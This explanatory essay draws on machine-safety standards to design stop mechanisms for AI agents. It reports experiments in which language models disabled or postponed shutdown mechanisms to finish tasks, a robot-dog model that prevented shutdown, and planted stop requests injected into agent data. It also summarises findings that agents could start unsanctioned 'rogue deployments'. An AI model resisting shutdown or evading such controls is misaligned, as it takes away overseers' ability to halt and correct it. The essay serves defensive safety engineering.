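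This suits the conveyor because a stopped belt is safe. Suppose a neural network sets the belt's speed according to how many parcels a camera sees. A small safety program compares the belt's speed with a fixed maximum and opens both contactors if the belt runs faster. Whatever speed the network sets, the belt can't stay above the maximum for longer than the safety program and contactors take to react. The program needs only a speed sensor and one comparison, which an engineer can test thoroughly.

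The doer can make frequent mistakes without endangering anyone, although each one may stop the belt and annoy the staff. The designer can therefore put most of the effort that safety software requires into the checker.

Choosing the limits is harder. If they are too wide, the machine can do harm within them. ISO and IEC point out in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that simple limits may also be too tight. The learned controller then behaves much like the limiter and is of little benefit to the owner. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

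### Machine learning in the safety standards

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024 as guidance rather than requirements. At the time, mature safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. TR 5469 assigns each use of AI a level based on its role in the machine, and the table gives examples of these levels for the conveyor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the conveyor |
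|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety system and able to make decisions automatically | a camera model that trips the stop by itself |
| A2 | part of the safety system but unable to make such decisions | a model that looks for signs of contactor wear |
| B1, B2 | used only while people develop the safety system | a model that helps to write the safety program |
| C | outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | a model whose mistakes make the stop necessary more often |
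| D | no effect on the safety function, because of sufficient separation | a model that forecasts tomorrow's parcels |

The report also sorts the technology into classes. Class I contains AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to belong to class II or III.

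At level D, designers can follow existing safety principles even for class III, and the model may keep learning while the machine runs. According to the report, there are no known adequate methods for class III at any other level. Whether an unverifiable model is acceptable may therefore depend on how well the designer has separated it from the safety function. The report gives a hypervisor as one way to separate them.

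A learned controller that runs the belt could be placed at level C or level D of the scheme. If the separation is good, the controller cannot weaken the stop, which suggests level D. But a controller that often drives the belt too fast makes the stop necessary more often, and the report gives such a change in demand as an example of level C. A designer should at least estimate how often the stop will have to act, because a stop designed for a few emergencies a year may not be suitable for several a day.

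ISO and IEC are now preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 covers requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance on the same uses, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

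### When the trigger has to recognise the danger

A speed limit works as a trigger because a sensor can measure speed directly. Other dangers are harder to detect. A light curtain in front of the conveyor's roller stops the belt when anything breaks its beams, but it can't tell a sleeve from a parcel. If parcels have to pass through the same opening, the builder may want a camera with a neural network that recognises hands and clothing.

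The rest of the stop function can stay as simple as before, because the network's output only has to open the loops of the safety relay. But if the network fails to recognise a caught sleeve, the relay never receives a signal. If the network misses one caught sleeve in a hundred, a pair of contactors that fails once in 3,100 years does little to make the stop more reliable.

The problem is worse if the same network, or a similar one, also runs the belt. An unusual fabric could then cause the controller to keep the belt moving and the trigger to fail to detect the danger. Their failures would not be independent, even though they have separate paths to the motor.

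TR 5469 allows a monitor that itself uses AI, but the designer has to justify how independent it is of the system it monitors. The report suggests making learned components differ through, for example, separate teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware. It is uncertain how much independence these steps provide. The report leaves open how well diversity metrics can identify models that are more robust in combination, and there is no equivalent of a β backed by decades of experience.

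The report gives the example of training a simpler network on the main model's outputs and using it to predict how far those outputs can be trusted. Such a monitor may be useful, but it is especially hard to reconcile with independence because it learns partly from the model it is supposed to check and could learn some of the same mistakes.

Engineers can sometimes avoid a learned trigger by having the safety system check a simpler condition. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to self-driving cars. A neural network recognises objects and plans the route, while a separate safety layer checks only whether something is in the way. The safety layer uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and a conventional geometric method instead of a neural network.

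For this method, the engineers can state which obstacles it is certain to find. At a distance x, it detects anything whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.2 metres, the guarantee at 40 metres would cover every obstacle at least one metre tall. From this the engineers calculate a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the neural network misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

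The guarantee holds only if the sensors work and the obstacle is standing still or moving away. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The simple detector also cannot identify objects, and in the earlier version of the design it could not determine whether an object was in the car's lane, so the car might brake for a vehicle parked out of its way at the side of the road.

To reduce this braking, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. They note that safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using learned information that nobody can verify, but they argue for an exception when that information does not feed into the function whose failures the layer guards against, here obstacle detection. They rule out borrowing anything from an earlier stage on which obstacle detection depends, because one fault there could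 mislead both layers.

This exception has a drawback when lane and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe command, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The last column uses the invented values f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe command if both detections fail | Example |
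|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 60% |
| Safety layer without lane information | f₁ | 20% |
| Safety layer with lane information | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 36% |

Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because their guarantee covered only faults in obstacle detection. They argue that a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway, like a car with broken brakes, and that no Simplex design is guaranteed to handle such faults.

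This is a fair defence of the guarantee as they state it. But their definition of independence requires only that one function not feed into the other. Lane and obstacle detection can meet it while using the same camera image, or even the same early layers of a neural network. Glare from a low sun could then cause both to fail at once. The safety layer might detect a parked lorry with its own lidar and still ignore it, because the neural network has placed the lorry in another lane.

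On the conveyor, the builder can avoid this trade-off if the camera only adds stops. The light curtain and the emergency stop button keep their own contacts in the safety relay's loops, and the camera can open the loops but never close them or mute the light curtain. If the network falsely detects a sleeve, the belt stops needlessly. If it misses a real one, the worker still has whatever protection the curtain and the button provide. When only the camera can recognise a danger, such as a loose sleeve passing through an opening that must stay clear for parcels, the only simple backup is a colleague who notices and presses the button.

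## Stop commands that the AI itself can alter, 2015 to 2026

A neural network that runs a conveyor can drive the belt too fast or fail to detect a caught sleeve, but it can't rewire the stop. An agent program that maintains a web shop can disable its own stop if that stop is only a file on the same server. Researchers have studied agents in this position since 2015. Most have tried to design an agent that won't interfere with its stop, and fewer have tried to build a stop that the agent can't alter.

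### Agents with a reason to resist

The theory starts from agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how well an outcome meets the agent's goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't fear death, because being switched off makes the coffee less likely to arrive.

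Suppose finishing an update is worth 10 to the web shop's agent, being stopped is worth 0, and there is a 20 per cent chance the administrator will press the stop button. The agent's expected utility is 8 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button, so it disables the button.

Rewarding the agent for being stopped might solve this. *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) looked for an addition to the utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises the result as, at best, an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In the example, a bonus of 10 for being stopped makes every option worth 10. With a smaller bonus the agent still disables the button, and with a larger one it switches itself off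 instead of doing the update.

An agent's indifference to the stop file is weak protection, because an agent that loses nothing by deleting the file may still do so in a routine clean-up.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied a different risk, that repeated interruptions can bias what an agent learns from rewards. If staff often stop a delivery robot on one route, the robot gets less reward there and may learn to avoid the route or the staff. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning methods do not acquire this bias in the long run. One of them, Q-learning, rates each action as if the best possible actions will follow it, so a later interruption does not lower the rating. They also showed how to adjust some other methods to avoid the bias. But they modelled an interruption as taking over the agent's actions, so the stop always worked in their model.

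*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticizes the coffee argument, pointing out that an agent may have several goals of different weights. Staying on may help with one goal without helping the whole set, for instance if the agent also gives weight to following the administrator's instructions. Whether an agent resists a stop therefore depends on which goals it has and how it weighs them.

### The off-switch game

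Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed what the agent is trying to achieve. In their game, a robot aims to maximise a human's utility but does not know exactly what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead, and E stands for the expected value. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

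For example, the web shop's agent might consider deleting some old records. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to the administrator and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the agent waits, an administrator who always decides correctly allows the deletion only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The incentive to wait is therefore 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a fully rational human, this incentive is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

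The result changes when the human makes mistakes. If the administrator decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the agent prefers to act without asking once e exceeds 40 per cent. A more confident agent reaches this point at a lower error rate. If it is 90 per cent sure that the deletion is good, the limit falls to 10 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the child an off switch.

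This is a poor fit for an emergency stop. ISO 13850 requires that people be able to press the button without having to consider the consequences. Some presses will be mistaken, but the conveyor stops anyway. In the game, the robot accepts a stop only because the press is evidence about what the human wants. If the press were unrelated to that, as it would be if lightning triggered the button, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

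Even when the human always decides rationally, a robot may have reason to act without asking if each has information the other lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to delete files on a computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version its code is written for. Running version 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the computer. If the robot always asks, the person's best response is to refuse whenever the computer runs version 1.0, which also blocks code that would have worked. It can then be optimal for the robot to run some code without asking.

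### Making the stop an overriding goal

Thornley (2025), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved two theorems that generalize the difficulty. First, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Second, an agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate both theorems in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The theorems apply to agents with the kind of preferences that standard decision theory describes, and it is uncertain how well that theory describes a language model.

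Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. If the agent lost only 100 points by disobeying, a task worth 101 would justify disobedience. With lexical priority, the agent considers the task only when choosing between equally obedient options. Stopping should rank first only when the human says "shut down"; otherwise the agent should keep working and not seek a stop. Benavoli and colleagues admit that such a preference is hard to learn from the preference data used to train models.

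In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's primary goal, so that it does useful work only while it can't reach the off switch. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry the designers is enough for the agent to escape and reach a simple shutdown button just outside. For instance, designers worried about unrestricted web access can set up a public page that shuts the agent down on the first visit, and tell the agent about it.

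Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Unlike the button beside the Boston escalator, it doesn't need anyone to notice the danger. But Conitzer lists many ways it could go wrong. Before shutting down, the agent might start other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or make large changes in the world to prepare. If its earlier training taught it to complete every objective, it might postpone the shutdown until it had finished the work. The owners might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the agent, much as an electrician might bridge a feedback loop to get a conveyor moving.

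These proposals assume that designers can give an agent the goal they intend. Conitzer acknowledges that imperfect training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective in tests but fails to pursue it in untested situations. The first large experiments on stopping language models confirmed that the models do not always allow shutdown when instructed to.

### Arithmetic problems and a shutdown notice

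Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and motivations of AI agents, announced initial results from such experiments on social media and published a fuller account in July 2025. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports a larger study of thirteen language models with more than 100,000 trials.

Each model had a short series of simple arithmetic problems and requested them one at a time with a command. After a few problems, the model received a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. A model that obeyed would be unable to finish the series. The shutdown mechanism was part of the environment where the model worked, and the model could change it with commands.

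Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working. How often they did so varied greatly between models. Some interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials (95 per cent confidence interval 96 to 98) even when explicitly told not to.

Both the wording and the position of the instruction mattered. A language model usually receives a system prompt from whoever runs the application and a user prompt from the person making a request. Developers generally intend the system prompt to take precedence, but Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user prompt. An engineer who put the instruction in the system prompt to give it priority would therefore have made the stop less reliable.

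### A red button on a robot dog

In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* moved the test to a physical robot. A language model had the task of patrolling a room by controlling a robot dog. It received images from the robot's camera and issued movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

The button was physical, but pressing it worked through software that the model could edit. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Because there were only ten physical trials, their result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

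The model had no instruction about shutdown in these trials. Palisade Research reports that when researchers told it to allow shutdown, it resisted in 2 of 100 simulated trials. That is a large improvement, but an emergency stop that ignored one press in fifty would still be far too unreliable for a dangerous machine.

### Ambiguous instructions or a drive to finish

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind suggested a less alarming explanation for the arithmetic test results. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models had conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and were not clearly told which took priority. The researchers rebuilt the test, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning text that the model produced before each action.

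They ran each condition 1,000 times:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User message says to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| User message puts shutdown above every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including harmless ones such as saving results, so the figure of 7 per cent does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade counted only successful interference. Google DeepMind also ran the last three conditions 500 times each on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and both models always complied.

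The last two rows are the best evidence against a general drive to survive. A model with such a drive should resist most when it faces permanent replacement, and should also resist after finishing its work, but neither happened. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the 84 per cent instruction, its reasoning text mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, the text also contained speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge.

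Even no failures in 1,000 runs is a weak basis for relying on the instruction. The true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 300, and that estimate applies only to the same model, task and wording. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions are robust in general. Its researchers also tried Palisade's clarified prompts, which removed less of the resistance than their own did.

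In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated some of the disputed tests. With Palisade's code and prompts, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's much larger sample. With prompts adapted from Google DeepMind's, it bypassed the shutdown in none of 100 runs. This supports Google DeepMind's finding for one model, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

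In *All Compute Is Food*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, offers a third explanation besides a survival drive and confusion. He argues that the models have a strong drive to complete tasks. Ladish agrees that they probably do not fear being switched off, and that ambiguous prompts are part of the cause. But Palisade also tried Google DeepMind's exact prompts on all its models, and according to Ladish, who gives no figures, some of them still resisted some of the time. This finding does not necessarily contradict the other two, since Google DeepMind tested only three models and the BlueDot participant tested one.

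Ladish attributes this behaviour to training, in which developers reward models for solving difficult problems and the models learn to get past obstacles. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal from December 2025, describes the result as models that "go hard" at tasks. In the same text, Palisade acknowledges that behavioural experiments mostly prove that a model can act in a certain way, and show less about when and why it does.

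Both sides think the models were trying to finish the task. They disagree about whether the models misunderstood which instruction had priority or understood it and continued anyway. Clarifying the instruction doesn't settle this, because it could increase compliance either by removing a misunderstanding or by giving obedience more weight relative to the task.

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that self-preservation would arise this way in any agent with a goal. A model may work out that staying on helps with its task, though for now explicit instructions outweigh that reasoning. The reader doubted that developers could write an instruction for every harmful shortcut that a more capable model might find. Someone replied that resisting a stop to finish the current task is different from a lasting tendency to resist stops whatever the task. Instructions that state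 the right priority should remove the first kind of resistance but might not remove the second. The experiments give evidence only of the first.

### Stop requests with a signature

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested newer models in more varied settings in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents working on programming and command-line tasks, and noted how a model responded. The recordings came from two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real sessions between developers and an AI assistant. With seven models, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, they ran 63,000 tests.

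The researchers also addressed an ambiguity that the earlier studies had left open. A message that orders an agent to stop may come from its operator or from an attacker who has planted it in a file. Each model could therefore ask for a check of the message's digital signature to confirm that the trusted operator had sent it.

Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on the first benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the second and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions. The table gives the results for the second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, including separate runs without the signature check. The last column covers tests in which the researchers planted an unauthorised stop request in data the model read during its task, so the model was wrong to stop.

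| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on 32 planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a way to check the source of a stop request, the models tended either to obey planted requests or to ignore genuine ones. Gemini usually obeyed genuine requests but also stopped for most of the planted ones. Qwen ignored all the planted requests and nearly half the genuine ones. A conveyor's builder hardly faces this trade-off, because a false stop delays work by a few minutes and only someone beside the belt can press the button. But if an AI agent obeys any text telling it to stop, anyone who can add text to a file it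 opens can stop it.

The signature check helped most models greatly, but models still failed to comply with some requests they had verified. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check. Kimi confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Another time, it treated a warning about its token budget (the amount of text it may process) as a reason to work faster, although the message told it to stop.

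Part of this may be due to the test's instructions, which listed postponing and refusing among the possible responses, so a model could reasonably have thought that they were allowed. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses from the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The wording explains less of the result on the benchmarks, where the model continued with the task in most non-compliant responses.

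### A single channel through the controller

Whichever explanation of the motive is right, all three stops had the same engineering problem. Each relied on a single channel that ran through the system it was meant to stop. In the arithmetic test, the model could use its own commands to alter the mechanism that was supposed to stop it. The robot dog had a physical button, but pressing it only sent an input to editable software, much as a conveyor's emergency stop does when it is wired to an ordinary controller input. ShutdownMod had no stop mechanism, so the request took effect only if the model complied.

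Better instructions can make this channel more dependable, but they do not add a second channel. If the web shop's administrator put a stop file in two folders and also told the model to obey both, a model that gave the task priority could still defeat all three measures. Because the measures would share this cause of failure, the common cause factor β used in the machine standards would be close to 100 per cent, and duplication would add almost no protection.

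The measured rates also differ from a contactor's failure rate because these failures depend on the wording and the situation, which makes them systematic rather than random. Qwen ignored 11.7 per cent of requests in one setting, 0.9 per cent in another, and 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop in the developer sessions. An operator cannot use an average over prompts that researchers chose to predict how likely the next prompt is to fail.

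None of the experiments tested a stop outside the model's reach. The 97 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often a shutdown would fail if it came from the cloud provider's control plane or cut the robot dog's battery supply. Ladish, who did not consider these models a threat to human control, says in the interview that a user could still disable access to such a model and that its developer could switch it off in the data centre. The experiments matter because people may use later models in places where the only stop is one the model can alter.

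*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical study of shutdown, describes four steps. The AI system acts, a human decides whether to order a stop, the system decides whether to obey, and then the system and any subagents it has created either shut down or don't. On the conveyor, a button in the coil's supply line removes the third step, because the stop doesn't depend on the controller. An outside stop for an AI model would remove the same step.

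Even if the stop button is well wired, the model's earlier actions can influence whether anyone orders a stop. The administrator of the web shop may know about the agent's work mainly from the agent's own reports. If those reports leave out a problem, the administrator has no reason to press the button.

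## Independent stops in the servers, accounts and networks that run a model

An outside stop has to act on something the agent needs and cannot change. For the conveyor, that is the motor's current. An AI agent needs a model, a program, servers, accounts and a network, and several companies may control them.

### Six places to halt an agent

In October 2026, Perez listed six places where someone could halt a running agent. The deployer in the table is the company that puts the agent to work, such as the web shop.

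| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | model provider | ends new output | instructions already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | deployer | cuts the agent program off from a tool | the program, which may turn to another tool |
| The agent program's server | deployer or cloud operator | ends the program on that server | the model, and the program if it starts again elsewhere |
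| The model's servers | model provider | ends the model's answers | the agent program, with its calls to tools already issued |
| The processors | chip maker or regulator | withholds computing hardware | hardware that its owner already has |
| The power supply | utility or data centre | switches off the equipment | whatever the agent has set off on other systems |

None of these halts undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages or changing records, and its payments still go through. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that would show what happened. Perez doesn't regard the six sites as a complete list and mentions another, the channel a group of agents used to exchange messages, which came to light in July 2026.

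In the web shop, the model and the agent program share one rented server, so powering off that server halts both. If the model ran on its developer's computers, the shop could not halt it. The developer could block the shop's account, but it could hardly switch off the computers, because many other customers use them.

The web shop can act alone at two of the six sites. It decides which tools and services the agent program may reach, and as the cloud provider's customer it can shut down the server. Its administrator can therefore build one channel at each of these two sites.

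### Two channels for the web shop

Suppose the administrator wants a stop comparable to the conveyor's two-contactor circuit. In the safe state, the agent can no longer change the shop's data or send anything out.

Channel A takes away the agent program's access. It revokes the program's credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to log in to the shop's database, mail and payment services, so that no program can log in with them, wherever it runs. It also closes the network gateway, the single point through which all the server's traffic passes. This blocks traffic from the server whatever credentials the program uses.

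Channel B powers off the server through the cloud provider's control plane. Either channel should be enough to stop the agent as long as it runs only on this server. The shop's database has to be on the other side of the gateway, because channel A would not stop the agent from damaging a database on its own server.

On the conveyor, no wire runs from the controller to the inputs of the safety relay. The equivalent here is an agent program whose accounts have no rights over the gateway, the cloud account, or the identity system that issues and checks credentials. The administrator can verify this by listing each account's rights. The list should also cover indirect influence, such as scripts the agent writes that staff use to configure the gateway. Mistakes in those scripts can affect the gateway even though the agent has no login there.

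A stop command for a server travels over a network, so the stop mechanism has to verify who sent it. The agent must not do this check itself, because it can be deceived. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had posed as its owner.

The second channel also needs a second administrator. In a small company, the same person would probably manage both the gateway and the cloud account, so one mistake or stolen password could disable both channels. The shop might instead give channel B to an outside security firm, with an account that can only power off the server. That account is fairly safe to hand out, since the worst anyone can do with it is interrupt the shop's maintenance.

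### Access that expires

A contactor opens when its coil loses current, but a server normally runs until somebody shuts it down, and a password normally works until somebody revokes it. If the system that carries those commands fails, both keep working, so this kind of stop isn't fail-safe in the terms of the machine standards.

The administrator can reverse this by using credentials that expire after, say, fifteen minutes, and a gateway that closes unless it receives a renewal in the same time. A renewal service outside the agent's reach renews both until somebody presses stop. If that service crashes or loses its connection, the agent loses its access within fifteen minutes. Perez describes proposals to build the same kind of expiry into processors.

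The renewal must not depend on a signal from the agent program that it is still running. That would make the renewal an ordinary watchdog, which a program can keep resetting while doing the wrong thing. As Perez points out, the value of renewal depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

Expiry is also slow. An agent can do a lot of damage in fifteen minutes, so expiry is only a fallback for when a stop command fails to arrive. A sudden loss of access may also leave a customer's order half recorded. The administrator could give the agent program one minute to finish its current task, then cut it off whether or not it has finished. Only the final cutoff is independent, as with a conveyor that brakes for a fixed time before it loses torque.

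### Confirming the stop and blocking a restart

When the administrator shuts down the server, the control plane may display "stopped" because it has accepted the command, even if the server is still running. The conveyor's mirror contacts avoid this problem because they follow the actual position of the main contacts. For the web shop, an observer on another company's computers could count the running copies of the agent program and measure the traffic at the gateway.

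A system's real state can differ greatly from the intended one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes four tests of hacking ability, all from the same outside partner, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real external systems. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An observer measuring traffic leaving the test environment would probably have revealed the connection as soon as a model used it.

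As with the conveyor's feedback loop, the stop should count as unconfirmed until the observer explicitly reports no running instances and no traffic. If the observer sends no report, somebody has to investigate.

An unregistered instance is harder to detect. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, which is that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. An observer that checks only a list of approved instances would miss such a deployment, so the web shop's observer should also check what the cloud provider bills for and where the agent's credentials are being used.

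A stopped agent has to stay stopped. Many cloud systems automatically restart a program that has ended, which helps after a crash but would undo a deliberate stop. The web shop's stop therefore needs a latch, like the one on an emergency stop button. Until a named person resets the latch, the renewal service issues no credentials for the agent and the cloud account blocks any attempt to start a server for it. That person can reset the latch only after the observer has confirmed the stop, and resetting it does not restart the agent.

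### Testing one channel at a time

Contactors wear out, but the web shop's channels are more likely to fail because something has changed. An account expires, a new database accepts logins that the identity system doesn't control, or the provider alters its control plane. The fault has no immediate effect and remains until a test or an emergency reveals it.

Suppose such a change silently breaks a channel once every four years on average. With a yearly test, the fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the channel is broken for one eighth of the time. With a monthly test, this falls to about 1 per cent.

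In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report.

As on the conveyor, each channel needs to be tested alone, since pressing the stop button is not enough of a test. The administrator should disable channel B, trigger channel A, and check with the observer that all traffic has ended, then swap the channels and repeat. The observer needs a test too. The administrator could start an extra, harmless instance unannounced and see whether the people who run the observer find it. These tests have to use the real accounts and gateway, so the shop must accept a short interruption to its maintenance work each month.

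### Five faults in the stop

The table follows five faults through this design. It assumes that the stop button triggers both channels at once.

| Fault | Does the agent stop? | When does the fault come to light? | What blocks the next start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane down | it loses its access through channel A, but its program keeps running | at once, because the observer still counts an instance | the missing confirmation |
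| Observer cut off | yes, through both channels | at once, because its reports cease | the missing confirmation |
| Copy elsewhere | only in part; the copy loses access to the shop's systems but keeps running | when the observer notices it in bills or login records, or when it does harm | the observer's count, if it includes the copy |
| Jobs already queued | yes, but the jobs still run | when they run, unless somebody checks the queues | nothing, unless the reset requires empty queues |
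| One administrator login for both channels | yes, while the login works and nobody misuses it | in a review of the accounts; ordinary tests succeed | nothing reliable, since the same login can lift the block |

The first two faults are much like a welded contactor and a broken feedback wire. One channel still works, and the fault blocks a restart.

The conveyor has no equivalent of a copy of the agent running elsewhere. Channel B has no effect on such a copy, because the shop's cloud account controls only the shop's servers. Revoking the credentials protects the shop's own systems, but somebody else has to switch the copy off. Perez recalls the Conficker worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet from November 2008. Containing it required voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register domain names. One participant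 later said that the coalition could not force anyone to do anything. A shop that finds a copy of its agent on a stranger's server would also have to rely on the goodwill of the stranger or the stranger's provider.

An administrator can prepare for queued jobs by keeping them in queues that the stop can freeze. If the agent has scheduled a price change for midnight and handed two thousand emails to a mail service, somebody can then review these jobs before they run. Perez proposes delaying actions that would otherwise be irreversible, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted data recoverable, as long as the possible harm justifies the wait. The delay gives channel A time to take effect. It would not suit every task, since an agent that blocks fraudulent orders has to act immediately.

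The order of the two channels also matters. If the server loses power first, the records in its memory are lost, and nobody may learn what the agent was doing. But delaying channel B until somebody copies those records gives the agent more time. The shop can avoid this choice by continuously sending the logs to a store that the agent can't alter, so that both channels can act at once.

The shared login is the most serious fault in the table, because every test of the stop would succeed.

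### Causes that disable both channels

Suppose each channel fails once in 100 stops, about the figure that monthly tests gave above. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10,000 stops. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that also disables the other (the share that the machine standards call β), the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

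or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of this comes from the shared causes. A third channel with the same shared causes would leave the result at about 1 in 1,000, whereas reducing the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth would improve it to about 1 in 5,000.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has the records to measure the real ones. But at least three shared causes are easy to find in real companies.

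Staff often log in to everything through one identity system. Channels A and B may both depend on it even if they have different administrators, so an outage would lock both administrators out. Expiring credentials limit the harm, because the agent can't renew its access during the outage either. A takeover of the identity system is worse, because whoever does it could give themselves rights to both channels. The outside firm that holds channel B therefore needs a login that the shop's identity system doesn't issue and can't reset.

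The cloud provider is another shared cause of failure. If the gateway and the server run at the same provider, a single failure of the provider's control plane can prevent the shop from both closing the gateway and powering off the server. The shop could move the gateway to its own premises or to a second provider, and put the observer with a third. That is more expensive, and two providers may still buy their software or network connections from the same supplier.

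The third cause, which is new, is that the same model may write both the gateway's rules and the shutdown script. The web shop's agent already maintains software, and somebody will eventually suggest that it maintain these too. Even if it doesn't, staff may ask the model it runs on to write both. The two channels could then contain the same misunderstanding, much as two programs written from one faulty specification do. Separate accounts don't prevent this, but having different authors write the rules and the script might.

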